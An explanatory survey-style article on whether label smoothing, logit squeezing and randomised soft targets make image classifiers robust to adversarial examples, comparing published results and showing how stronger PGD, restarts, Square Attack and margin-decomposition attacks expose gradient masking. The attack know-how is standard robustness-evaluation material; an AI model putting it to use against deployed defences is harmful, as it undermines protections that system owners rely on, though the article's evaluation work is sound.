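where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Each wrong class pulls in its own direction, with a weight equal to its probability. In the earlier example of the cat picture, dog has about 70% of the total weight, so the attack concentrates on turning the cat into a dog. At α = 0.95, a network at its optimum gives every wrong class a probability of 0.095, and the attack tries to raise all nine wrong logits equally. It only needs one of them to overtake the correct logit. The margin loss avoids the problem by always pursuing the nearest rival.

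A fair comparison uses the lower of each network's two scores. On that basis, the best of the fifteen smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that Shafahi and colleagues report reaches 43.0%, below the 45.8% from adversarial training. One of the fifteen, with α = 0.9, has about 33% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 1% to 2% under single-step FGSM. Twenty steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as one, so either the table contains a mistake or PGD failed badly on that network.

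### Longer attacks on a squeezed network

Squeezing looked more promising, since the squeezed network in the table beat adversarial training on both losses. Shafahi and colleagues tested this network against stronger attacks. Restarting the cross-entropy attack from up to nine random points lowered the network's accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%. Lengthening the margin-loss attack lowered accuracy more, from 49.7% at 20 steps to 45.3% at 40, 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. The two tests were separate, so the 40.9% figure does not include any effect of restarts.

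They call these declines slight, but accept that the squeezed network is less robust than the adversarially trained one against such strong attacks. They say the squeezed network also trains faster and is more accurate, by about three points on clean pictures, roughly 15 points against weaker white-box attacks and about three points against transfer attacks. The faster training and higher clean accuracy are real benefits. The gain against weaker white-box attacks matters little, because an attacker with full access to the network can use a stronger attack. The gain against transfer attacks is uncertain, because they copied the adversarially trained network's transfer scores from the original paper instead of running the same attacks on both networks.

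They also checked for gradient masking in two ways. First, they raised the perturbation limit until the attacker could change the picture completely, and accuracy fell to zero. This rules out a total failure of PGD, but PGD could still miss many adversarial examples at a small limit. At ε = 50/255, more than six times the usual limit, the model still classified 14.5% of the attacked pictures correctly. Second, they plotted the loss around eight pictures along two random directions and found no sign of a jagged surface. Eight pictures are a small sample, and the random directions may not include those an attacker would follow.

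On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network kept 37.1% accuracy under 7-step PGD and 26.0% under 200 steps. The adversarially trained network was less accurate under both attacks, but its accuracy fell less, from 20.1% to 16.5%. The comparison favoured squeezing, because the other network had been trained against only a two-step attack, and the reported attacks all used the cross-entropy loss, which had already proved misleading on CIFAR-10.

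### The case for gradient masking

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had already tested logit squeezing with Gaussian noise against much stronger attacks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Kannan and colleagues had not released their squeezed networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They then searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps for PGD, and restarted the attack up to 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on the other two datasets. The table compares accuracy under the default and strongest attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the attacker had to make the network predict a particular wrong class.

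| Dataset and limit | Squeezing: default | Squeezing: strongest | Adversarial training: default | Adversarial training: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | 12.8% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 16.3% |

Stronger attacks hurt both squeezed and adversarially trained networks, but they removed almost all of the apparent robustness from squeezing. On CIFAR-10, squeezing was 11 points ahead of adversarial training under the default attack but five points behind under the strongest.

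Mosbach and colleagues traced this to the shape of the loss around each picture. Squeezing left many local peaks, where a small-step attack gets stuck because every small change lowers the loss. On MNIST, the default attack moved each pixel by 0.01 per step. Increasing this to about 0.2 and running 200 steps instead of 40 cut the squeezed network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%. Extra restarts then cut it to 5.0%. For some digits, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example, so the nine restarts in Shafahi and colleagues' test could easily miss them all.

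Square Attack, which does not use gradients and so cannot be misled by them, confirmed the result. It changes the colours in randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that help. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that a single run of up to 20,000 queries left the same squeezed networks with 2.6% accuracy on MNIST and 7.2% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attack did far better using only the network's outputs than default PGD did with full access to the weights, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. However, not every attack that uses only outputs is enough. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the outputs, and the squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy.

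These results apply more directly to Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST networks than to their CIFAR-10 ones. One of their squeezed MNIST networks, with the same amount of noise as Mosbach and colleagues' network, scored 72.4% under the default attack. That is close to the 70.6% Mosbach and colleagues started from, so its accuracy would probably have collapsed in the same way. On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a different network, less noise and twice the perturbation limit. Their 1.7% suggests that the squeezed network's 40.9% at 8/255 is too high, but because of these differences it is not an estimate of the correct figure.

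Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that label smoothing with Gaussian noise does not make a network more robust. They reasoned that the loss of a robust network should curve little around a picture, and used this to measure both the strength of adversarial examples and the robustness of a network. They also added a test for masked gradients based on black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a restricted version of ImageNet. Some of the defences they identified as false performed up to 32% worse than under earlier measures.

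Their conclusion fits the weaknesses in Shafahi and colleagues' own results, especially the disagreement between the two losses and the lack of any improvement against transfer attacks on MNIST. Noise and heavy smoothing made the standard attacks of the time less effective, but there is no good evidence that they can replace adversarial training. Fu and colleagues concluded much the same about smoothing without noise, even though it scored highly under many gradient attacks.

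## Does the robustness survive stronger attacks?

Label smoothing alone does not protect a network against strong white-box attacks. Summers and Dinneen (2019, *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*) and Fu and colleagues both tested it without added noise or adversarial training. In both studies, the smoothed network scored well under short attacks but lost nearly all its robust accuracy under stronger ones. Their findings on transfer attacks differ sharply, and nobody has fully explained why the short attacks fail.

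### A thousand steps instead of ten

Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Each PGD step moved every value by 0.0078, about a quarter of the limit, regardless of the number of steps. They do not report the smoothing strength used for their scores, but they plot the logits of a network at α ≈ 0.83 (0.75 in their convention).

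| Attack | Smoothed | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| FGSM | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Under FGSM, smoothing beats adversarial training by four points, and its clean accuracy is only half a point below that of one-hot training. But it gives almost no protection against 1,000 steps of PGD. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so the longer attack does not defeat every defence.

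SPSA uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Summers and Dinneen ran it on only 1,000 images, so the difference between 8.9% and 7.2% is within sampling error. The comparison with 20-step PGD, which left 34.4%, is more informative. SPSA takes far more computation, but an attacker with access to the weights should not need a thousand steps to match one without it.

FGSM is especially easy to defeat. When Summers and Dinneen lowered the correct class's target probability by just 0.01 (α ≈ 0.011), accuracy under FGSM jumped from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually with the smoothing strength. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, had a similar effect, raising accuracy under FGSM to 30.8% but leaving accuracy under 10-step PGD at zero. The original 2016 case for smoothing as a defence relied on FGSM, so these results greatly weaken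 it.

The apparent robustness also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the smoothed network kept 11.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.9% under 10-step PGD. On SVHN, with a larger perturbation limit of 12/255, it kept 50.8% and 4.4%. Under the same 10-step attacks, adversarially trained networks kept 23.9% on CIFAR-100 and 39.6% on SVHN. Summers and Dinneen did not investigate why CIFAR-10 was so different. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network kept 34.2% on CIFAR-100 under PGD, so even scores under ordinary attacks vary widely between set-ups.

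### What each stronger attack changes

Fu and colleagues used a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and smoothed at α = 0.9. They chose that strength because it gave the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. This is risky because if smoothing works by making PGD miss adversarial examples, they will have picked the strength that makes it miss the most.

Their attacks differ in several settings at once, so the table lists the settings next to the results. All use the 8/255 limit.

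| Attack | Steps and step size | Restarts | Loss | Smoothed | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 of ε/5 | none | cross-entropy | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD | 20 of ε/10 | none | cross-entropy | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD | 40 of ε/20 | none | cross-entropy | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| PGD | 20 of ε/10 | none | margin | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| Multi-targeted | 20 of ε/10 | 18 | margin, one chosen class at a time | 25.0% | 50.3% |
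| Auto-PGD | 100, adaptive | 1 | cross-entropy | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Diversified starts | 20 of ε/10 | 20 | margin | 0.15% | 49.1% |

The smoothed network's accuracy was nine to eleven points higher under 20 or 40 steps of PGD than under 10. FGSM, which takes a single step, reduced accuracy to 67.2%, so it also found more adversarial examples than 20 or 40 steps of PGD did. An attack that reliably increased the loss would not get weaker with more steps. PGD probably did so here because Fu and colleagues shortened the steps as they added more, keeping the total distance at 2ε. Summers and Dinneen kept the step size fixed, so their 1,000 steps could cover 260 times the perturbation limit. Extra steps helped the attack in their study but not in Fu and colleagues', and the two results are compatible if the attack needs long steps or a large total distance to leave a region where the gradient is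 misleading.

Changing the loss alone made almost no difference (74.8% versus 74.1%). This is surprising given Shafahi and colleagues' results for smoothing with noise, where one network lost 13 points from the same change. Fu and colleagues' network must have had a problem that the margin loss does not fix.

At each restart, the multi-targeted attack tries to raise the logit of one chosen wrong class above that of the correct class. Eighteen restarts allow two attempts at each of the nine wrong classes. The drop to 25.0% shows that for about half of all test pictures, the ordinary attack missed an adversarial example that a different target or a fresh start could find. The experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from changing the target and how much from starting again.

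Auto-PGD sets its step sizes automatically and can take larger steps. Fu and colleagues label the 6.9% result AutoAttack, but Auto-PGD is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and running all four could only have lowered the figure.

The most damaging attack changed where the search begins. It spends its first steps pushing the network's outputs in a randomly chosen direction, then attacks from there. These diversified starts produce more varied outputs than random pixel noise, which hardly changes them. Apart from the choice of target, the attack closely matches the multi-targeted one in its loss, steps and number of restarts, yet it left accuracy at 0.15%, compared with 25.0% for the multi-targeted attack. This comparison is the best evidence in the table about which single change matters most.

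The original Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a change with small Euclidean length and can start outside the permitted limit, gave a similar result. The smoothed network kept 8.5% accuracy when Fu and colleagues started the attack from a completely black image, and 37.8% when they started it from the picture itself. The adversarially trained network's accuracy differed by one percentage point between the two starting points. An attack that starts next to the picture is more likely to get stuck there.

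Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found a similar result in *Imbalanced Gradients*, where they trained the same kind of WideResNet with a smoothing parameter of 0.5 and no adversarial training. Its accuracy was 48.09% under FGSM, 10.86% under PGD and 0.00% under their own attack. Across the three studies, the lowest accuracies for smoothing alone on CIFAR-10 are 7.2%, 0.15% and 0%.

### The conflict over transfer attacks

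The white-box results settle whether adversarial examples exist, but not whether an attacker without the weights would find them. The two main studies contradict each other on the second question. Both computed PGD examples on an ordinary network and tried them on a smoothed one.

| | Summers and Dinneen | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 18-layer ResNet | WideResNet-34-10 |
| Smoothing strength α | not given (0.83 in the logit plot) | 0.9 |
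| Perturbation limit | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| PGD steps | 10 | not given |
| Smoothed target | 66.7% | 8.2% |
| Adversarially trained target | 69.8% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary target | 26.8% | not tested |

The limits are practically identical, and the smoothing strengths are probably close too. If Summers and Dinneen used the strength in their plot, the predicted logit gap is 1.1, compared with 0.75 for Fu and colleagues. That difference alone is unlikely to account for 58 points.

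A stronger attack by Fu and colleagues does not seem enough to explain the difference in results. Ten steps is not many, and they may have used more, but an attack that was simply stronger should have hurt both kinds of target more. Their attack took 1.7 points off the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy, whereas Summers and Dinneen's took 6.0 points off theirs.

The remaining difference is between the networks. Fu and colleagues' ordinary WideResNet scored 95.4% on clean pictures, and Summers and Dinneen's ordinary ResNet scored 87.4%. Adversarial examples transfer best between networks that have learned similar things, and two large, accurate networks trained on the same pictures may resemble each other more than two weaker ones. This is a guess, and testing it would require the result missing from the table, an ordinary WideResNet's accuracy against the same attack. If that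 accuracy were 0%, smoothing would have helped slightly, but if it were 27%, smoothing would have made the network more vulnerable to transferred examples. Without that control, the 8.2% shows that the smoothed network is vulnerable but not how much smoothing helped or hurt.

Summers and Dinneen included the control, and smoothing had a 40-point advantage on CIFAR-10. They also tried a stronger attack, computed on a second smoothed network with 1,000 steps instead of ten, which lowered accuracy only from 67.3% to 60.8%. They concluded that smoothing still has a place as a black-box defence. Their CIFAR-100 results are much less encouraging. With the same method and kind of network, the smoothed target kept 37.0% accuracy against examples from an ordinary network and an ordinary target kept 33.3%, an advantage of under four points.

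An attacker without access to the weights can also use SPSA, which needs only the network's output scores and left 8.9% accuracy. Smoothing might therefore hinder an attacker who has to prepare everything on another model and cannot query the target, at least on CIFAR-10, but it does little against one who can send many images and see the scores. Fu and colleagues still suggest smoothing where a low level of protection is needed quickly, because it takes little extra compute and keeps clean accuracy high, but their own result of 8.2% makes that hard to recommend. Resolving the conflict would require attacking ordinary and smoothed targets of both architectures from the same source models, at several smoothing strengths.

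### Do the gradients vanish?

One explanation is that smoothing makes gradients too small to be useful to an attacker. *Guidance Through Surrogate* makes this kind of argument using the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class i, which is pᵢ − qᵢ, the network's probability minus the target. The paper states that this derivative is always smaller with a smoothed target, and that training therefore produces a smooth loss surface near the training images, which leaves the attacker little gradient.

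The argument has two gaps. First, smoothing makes the derivative smaller only when the network is not already too confident for its smoothed target. If a network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.001, the derivative is 0.001 with a one-hot target but −0.089 with a smoothed target of 0.09. Second, and more importantly, these gradients are used to train the network, whereas the attacker's loss uses the true label without smoothing. For a ten-class network at the optimum for α = 0.9, the attacker's derivative with respect to the correct logit is 0.19 − 1 = −0.81. For the ordinary network in the earlier cat example it is 0.84 − 1 = −0.16, so at this last stage of the calculation the attacker's derivative is larger in size for the smoothed network.

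The gradients could still shrink between the logits and the pixels if the logits barely change with the input. This shrinkage alone would not affect FGSM or PGD unless the computer rounded the gradients to zero, because both attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Dividing the whole gradient by a thousand, for example, would leave every step unchanged.

Saturated outputs can cause that rounding, as *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found in classifiers for images from voting ballots, where a modified loss fixed the problem. The outputs of a heavily smoothed network are far from saturated.

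Gradient size may matter for attacks that don't take the gradient's sign, such as the original Carlini and Wagner attack and one designed by Fu and colleagues. The latter worked much better on the smoothed network with larger steps. A small gradient produces a small move in that attack, so the improvement could come from weak gradients, misleading ones or both. Ordinary PGD takes the sign, so only the gradient's direction can make it fail.

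### Misleading directions near the picture

Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, give a geometric account of how the direction could go wrong. They studied the features just below the logits, where each class occupies a roughly cone-shaped region and all the cones meet near the origin. Moving a feature vector straight towards the origin shrinks all the logits together, so confidence falls but the predicted class stays the same almost until the end. In their tests on trained networks, the prediction usually changed only in the last one or two of 100 equal steps.

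They then plotted the gradient of the loss for networks whose features they had reduced to two dimensions. The gradient pointed towards the origin when a picture's features were well aligned with the centre of its class, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same direction, and sideways across the nearest class boundary when they were poorly aligned. Smoothing made more pictures well aligned. On ImageNet, label smoothing of 0.1 lowered the success rate of FGSM against a 50-layer network from 67.2% to 61.6%.

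Park and colleagues regard this as improved robustness, but it could equally well mean that the attack is going in the wrong direction. If FGSM moves the image toward the origin while a decision boundary lies to one side, the image may be just as vulnerable as before to an attack that changes direction. They do show that the route through the origin requires large pixel changes, but that explains why FGSM fails, not why a sideways attack would. Their evidence comes from FGSM-type attacks and is not enough to distinguish between the two interpretations.

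The account does fit Fu and colleagues' otherwise puzzling result that the attacker's choice of loss made no difference. In a network at its optimum for α = 0.9, the correct logit is 0.75 above the rest, and the attacker's cross-entropy loss starts at −ln 0.19, or 1.66. Shrinking all the logits towards zero raises this loss to almost ln 10, or 2.30, but the network still gives the right answer. The same shrinking raises the margin loss from −0.75 to almost 0. An attack can therefore steadily increase either loss without causing an error.

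An attack cannot increase a scale-invariant loss just by shrinking the logits, so such a loss should work better than cross-entropy. *Guidance Through Surrogate* provides some indirect evidence for this in its tests of feature scattering, a form of adversarial training that also uses smoothed labels. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 64.2% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on CIFAR-100. With AutoAttack's ratio loss, which does not change when the logits are rescaled, it reduced accuracy to 48.9% and 3.0%. The ratio loss also concentrates on the strongest wrong class, so scale may not be the only reason for the difference. Auto-PGD also worked well with cross-entropy on Fu and colleagues' network, which had no adversarial training, so larger steps can escape whatever traps a short attack there.

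### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues give a more specific diagnosis, which they call imbalanced gradients. The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit, and each term has its own gradient. The gradients are imbalanced when one term dominates and pulls the attack in a poor direction.

They illustrate this with a single input that can move two units left or right. Moving right lowers the correct logit steeply, so the combined gradient points right, but the classifier is still correct at the far end. Moving left raises the wrong logit until it overtakes the correct one. An attack on the wrong logit alone would find this error, which an attack on the full margin never finds.

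Their margin decomposition attack uses this. For the first 20 steps it optimises only one of the two terms, alternating between them across restarts, and for the other 80 it optimises the full margin. The step size starts at 2ε and gradually shrinks. This attack reduced the smoothed WideResNet's accuracy from 10.86% to zero. Adding smoothing to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this improvement was illusory, because accuracy under the new attack went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

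They suggest that smoothing pushes all the wrong logits towards the same value, which flattens their gradients, so that the correct logit's term dominates. They also measured an imbalance ratio, which compares the pixels where each term dominates, and found that smoothing raised it, especially without adversarial training.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding the same amount to all ten logits, with the amount varying from picture to picture, leaves the probabilities and the logit gaps unchanged, so PGD takes exactly the same steps on either loss. But the gradients of the individual logits change, and the imbalance ratio can change with them. Two networks on which PGD behaves identically can therefore have different ratios, so the ratio cannot be what makes PGD fail. Ma and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of robustness, because one defence with a higher ratio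 than another was 11 points more robust.

Their attack still works, but there is a simpler explanation for why. They describe its first stage as a kind of adversarial initialisation, which searches for a good starting point. It also takes very large steps. These two changes were the most damaging in tests by Fu and colleagues, who object that blaming imbalance alone is too absolute. The single-term stage probably contributes something, because attacking the wrong logit alone beat attacking the full margin on several smoothed, adversarially trained networks. How much it contributes on a network trained only with smoothing is unknown.

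### Borrowing a direction from another network

An attacker can use a different network for guidance when the defended network's own gradients are misleading. *Guidance Through Surrogate* tested this on a defence designed to cause gradient masking, which combined smoothing with adversarial training on FGSM examples with unusually large random starts. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way to 0%. Accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75% as smoothing increased to α ≈ 0.83. Smoothing caused this rise, but the training also used the large random starts, so this is not a test of smoothing alone.

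The guided attack still changes the picture's pixels using the defended network's gradients, but its loss also pushes that network's outputs away from those for the clean picture and towards the second network's outputs for the attacked picture. The loss also rescales the logits using those of the second network. On a WideResNet trained with the masking recipe, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy at 72.9% on CIFAR-10 and 39.5% on CIFAR-100, while 50 guided steps left it at 29.7% and 1.6%. An ordinary, undefended network could serve as the second network.

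This supports the idea that the useful directions exist but the defended network's gradient does not point to them. *Guidance Through Surrogate* suggests that smoothing flattens the loss close to the training images and leaves large regions of adversarial examples further out. The attack results are consistent with this, though they do not show the regions directly. When training used ten-step attacks instead of FGSM, most of the masking disappeared, presumably because those attacks reach beyond the flat area and the network then trains on the adversarial examples they find there.

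Large steps, distant starting points and outside guidance all help an attack, apparently because they take it away from the immediate surroundings of the picture. It is less clear why smoothing shapes those surroundings as it does. Summers and Dinneen called the mechanism elusive, and Fu and colleagues left the question open. Park and colleagues offer a promising geometric account, but it has not been tested with strong attacks.

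### Checks for a claimed gain

Evaluation is still a weak point of the field. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on adversarial attacks, says non-rigorous evaluation has often held back progress even on small perturbations. The usual guide is still a checklist from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it for three requirements: attacks adapted to the defence, a varied set of attacks, and proof that the attacks have converged. For softened targets, the checklist leads to a sequence of tests like the following, with the least demanding first.

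1. State the smoothing strength and its convention, the architecture, the limit and the clean accuracy. Run every attack on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one as well. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets all bias results. Their AttackBench ranks attack implementations under equal conditions, which helps in choosing one.

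2. Vary the step size and the number of steps separately, and continue until accuracy stops falling. A score that rises with more steps, or that is lower under FGSM than under PGD, means that the attack has failed. Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network would have failed this check between 20 and 1,000 steps.

3. Restart from random and diversified points, and count a picture as robust only if it survives every run. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, scored small clothing-image classifiers in this way, with three random restarts. Smoothed networks need more variety than that.

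4. Change the objective. Use cross-entropy, the margin loss against each wrong class in turn, and a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.

5. Run all of AutoAttack, including the targeted versions of Auto-PGD and FAB in its current form. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, notes that when AutoAttack's designers re-evaluated more than 50 defended models, they found lower accuracy than before in all but one case, often by over ten points. It also copes well with the imbalance problem. Across the 17 adversarially trained defences that Ma and colleagues tested, their own combined attack never beat it by more than 0.4 points.

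6. Attack without the defended model's gradients, using SPSA or Square Attack and transfer from ordinary, smoothed and adversarially trained networks. If any of these does better than the white-box attacks, go back to the second check.

7. Design an attack for the defence itself. For softened targets, margin decomposition and surrogate guidance are the natural choices. This check matters because the standard warning signs can all be absent. Four of Ma and colleagues' defences passed the usual tests for masked gradients. On one of them, 100 restarts of 400 steps each still left 70.7%, and margin decomposition left about 45%. Automation may make such attacks cheaper to try. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark of how well language-model agents can break published image defences on their own, a task where anyone can verify success by measuring accuracy on the attacked pictures.

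8. Raise the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero. It should fall steadily on the way. In the ballot study, Auto-PGD behaved erratically on one network as the limit grew, which exposed a fault in the attack. Passing this check proves little, since the four defences above also fell to zero without any limit.

9. Judge the result by accuracy and not by the look of the loss surface. Durgule recorded the path of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified pictures per model and found similar loss curves and gradient alignment in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially.

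10. Repeat the whole sequence on a second dataset. Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network kept 41.7% on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD, and less than 1% on CIFAR-100.

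## What do random values on the wrong classes add?

Because uniform smoothing leaves a network open to strong attacks, an engineer might instead keep 0.91 for the correct class, such as cat, and split the remaining 0.09 randomly among the wrong classes. The effect depends mainly on how often the random values change. Values redrawn at every training step average out, so the result is ordinary label smoothing plus some noise. If the values stay fixed, the network can learn them, and if the randomness also changes which class counts as correct, learning them makes the network easier to attack.

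No published study appears to compare, under strong attacks, random and uniform non-target values with the same average. The answer therefore rests on a short mathematical argument and on experiments with related schemes.

### Four ways to randomise a target

Suppose there are only four classes: cat, dog, ship and truck. The target for a cat picture gives 0.7 to cat and shares the other 0.3 among dog, ship and truck as 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03, in random order. There are three ways to apply this, and a fourth that randomises the whole label:

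- Redrawn values: the computer shuffles the three numbers again every time the picture comes up in training.
- Values fixed per picture: the computer shuffles them once for each picture before training, and the picture keeps its target.
- Values fixed per class: the computer shuffles them once for each class, so all cat pictures share one target.
- Flipped labels: the picture gets a one-hot target, usually for cat but sometimes for a class picked at random. The computer can redraw these flips at every step or make them once and keep them.

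### Redrawn values average out

In the cross-entropy loss, −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, the target's entries appear only as multipliers, so the loss is linear in the target. Suppose the computer draws a random target T, and that the average target for the picture's class is q̄. Suppose also that the draw depends neither on anything else about the picture nor on the network's current weights. Then

E[−Σ Tᵢ ln pᵢ] = −Σ E[Tᵢ] ln pᵢ = −Σ q̄ᵢ ln pᵢ

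The right-hand side is the ordinary loss for the target q̄. The gradient with respect to the weights, −Σ Tᵢ ∇ln pᵢ, is also linear in the target, so its average over the random targets is the gradient for q̄. If all the wrong classes have the same average value, q̄ is a smoothed target, and the scheme is label smoothing plus gradient noise.

In the four-class example, each wrong class averages (0.2 + 0.07 + 0.03)/3 = 0.1, which is label smoothing with α = 0.4. Suppose the network already predicts (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the optimum for that strength. If the target this time is (0.7, 0.2, 0.07, 0.03), the gradient with respect to the logits (the prediction minus the target) is

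(0, −0.1, 0.03, 0.07)

so this step pushes the dog logit up and the ship and truck logits down. The next shuffle pushes them differently. Over the six possible orders, each wrong class gets each of the three numbers twice, and the pushes on every logit cancel. Uniform smoothing would have given a gradient of zero every time. Random values keep disturbing the network around the same optimum.

Redrawn soft values add more gradient noise than uniform smoothing, which adds none, but less than redrawn label flips. In the example, the squared length of the noise from the soft values is 0.1² + 0.03² + 0.07², or about 0.016. Flipped labels with the same average target produce noise with a mean squared length of 1 − Σ q̄ᵢ² = 0.48, about thirty times as much. No other scheme with this average is noisier, because the squares of a target's entries add up to at most 1, and only a one-hot target reaches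 1.

The noise could still matter, because two schemes with the same average gradient at any given weights can follow different paths through training and end at different networks. The argument doesn't establish whether the noisier path leads to a more or less robust network. However, averaging over a batch of 128 pictures with independent draws reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of 128.

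One published defence draws soft targets at random, but it makes too many other changes to isolate the effect of the randomness. In *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) draw each target from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities. They describe uniform label smoothing as a special case of their method. By the linearity argument, this is true only on average, because individual draws are still random. During training they also adjust the distribution to make the loss as large as possible, which moves the average target away from uniform. They also add Gaussian noise to the pictures and use Mixup.

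For a CIFAR-10 network, Cheng and colleagues report at least 20% better accuracy under PGD than adversarial training, with training at least five times faster. Smoothing with Gaussian noise had already produced high PGD scores that did not hold up, so this comparison is weak evidence until it is repeated with stronger attacks. Testing whether the randomness itself helps would also require replacing each random draw with its average and leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

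### Where the averaging fails

The argument holds only if the loss has a gradient that is linear in the target. Squared error also meets this condition, because its gradient with respect to the outputs is proportional to the output minus the target. Absolute error does not, because it pulls each output towards the median of the target values instead of their mean. If a wrong class is given targets of 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03 equally often, its mean target is 0.1 but its median is 0.07. Under absolute error, random targets would therefore shift the optimum as well as add noise.

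It also fails when an attack uses the random target. In adversarial training, if the attack's loss contains the random target, the attacked picture depends on the draw. For any one perturbation δ, the loss is linear in the target, but the maximum over all δ is convex, so

E[max over δ of L(x + δ, T)] ≥ max over δ of L(x + δ, q̄)

Because the attacker sees each draw of the random values before choosing δ and can exploit it, the average loss is at least as large as with uniform smoothing, and usually larger.

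Using the random label only in the attack has a different effect. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. They flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels when computing the training attack, but kept the true labels for the weight update. The more labels they flipped, the higher the clean accuracy and the lower the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If a cat's label is flipped to dog, the attack moves the picture away from the dog class, often further into the cat class, so the network learns from an easy picture instead of a hard one. Flipping labels only in the weight update reduced robust overfitting.

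Finally, the draw must be independent of the current weights, as a fresh draw always is. A draw made before training and already used fifty times is not independent, because the weights have adapted to it.

### Flipping labels at every step

The clearest test of the averaging argument concerns clean accuracy. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing each image's label, with probability α, by one drawn uniformly from all K classes, with a new draw at each training step. The draw can return the correct class, so the correct label has probability 1 − α + α/K and every other label has probability α/K. These probabilities are the entries of a smoothed target of strength α.

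Xie and colleagues note that soft labels and flipped labels have the same expected gradient. This is true for cross-entropy, the loss they say they are considering, but it would be false for the gradients as they write them, which use the absolute difference between target and output. They compared the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using LeNet, a small convolutional network. Soft labels gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, while flipped labels improved it significantly. This suggests that the gradient noise had a benefit beyond the effect of the average target.

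The gains were modest. Without data augmentation, flips at α = 0.2 cut LeNet's error on MNIST from 0.86% to 0.66%, and flips at α = 0.1 cut it on CIFAR-10 from 22.5% to 20.3%. Dropout alone did about as well on MNIST (0.68%) and better on CIFAR-10 (19.4%). Flips helped more when training data was scarce, reducing the error from 10.9% to 6.4% with only 600 MNIST digits. Xie and colleagues compare the method to averaging many networks that share weights but were trained on different sets of labels.

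Their finding that soft labels do not improve accuracy does not hold generally. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), label smoothing alone improved a larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than four points. That study also used random labels in a different way. It added output layers trained to predict them and penalised the features that made this prediction possible. The penalty helped when there was little or no smoothing, but added nothing once smoothing was well tuned. Noise may therefore be useful mainly where smoothing is absent or poorly tuned.

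Xie and colleagues did not attack their networks, so their comparison isn't direct evidence about robustness. Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022) came close to making a second comparison in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*. They smoothed either all the labels or a random half of them on MNIST, and found similar accuracy and a similar fall in overconfidence. If the random half changes at every step, this kind of result is expected from linearity, because smoothing half the labels is, on average, the same as smoothing all of them at half the strength. But they were studying attacks that reveal which pictures were in the training set, and did not measure misclassification under attack.

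Flips and smoothing can even stand in for each other. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) considers a two-class dataset in which a share e of the labels is already wrong. If r* is the best smoothing strength for clean labels, the best strength for the noisy ones is

r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

If labels are flipped at rate e and then smoothed at strength r, the correct class has an average target of 1 − e − r/2 + er. Setting this equal to 1 − r*/2 and solving for r gives the formula. If r* is 0.2 and 10% of the labels are wrong, r is zero, because the flips alone lower the average to 1 − r*/2. With more flips, r becomes negative, and the target for the given label must exceed 1.

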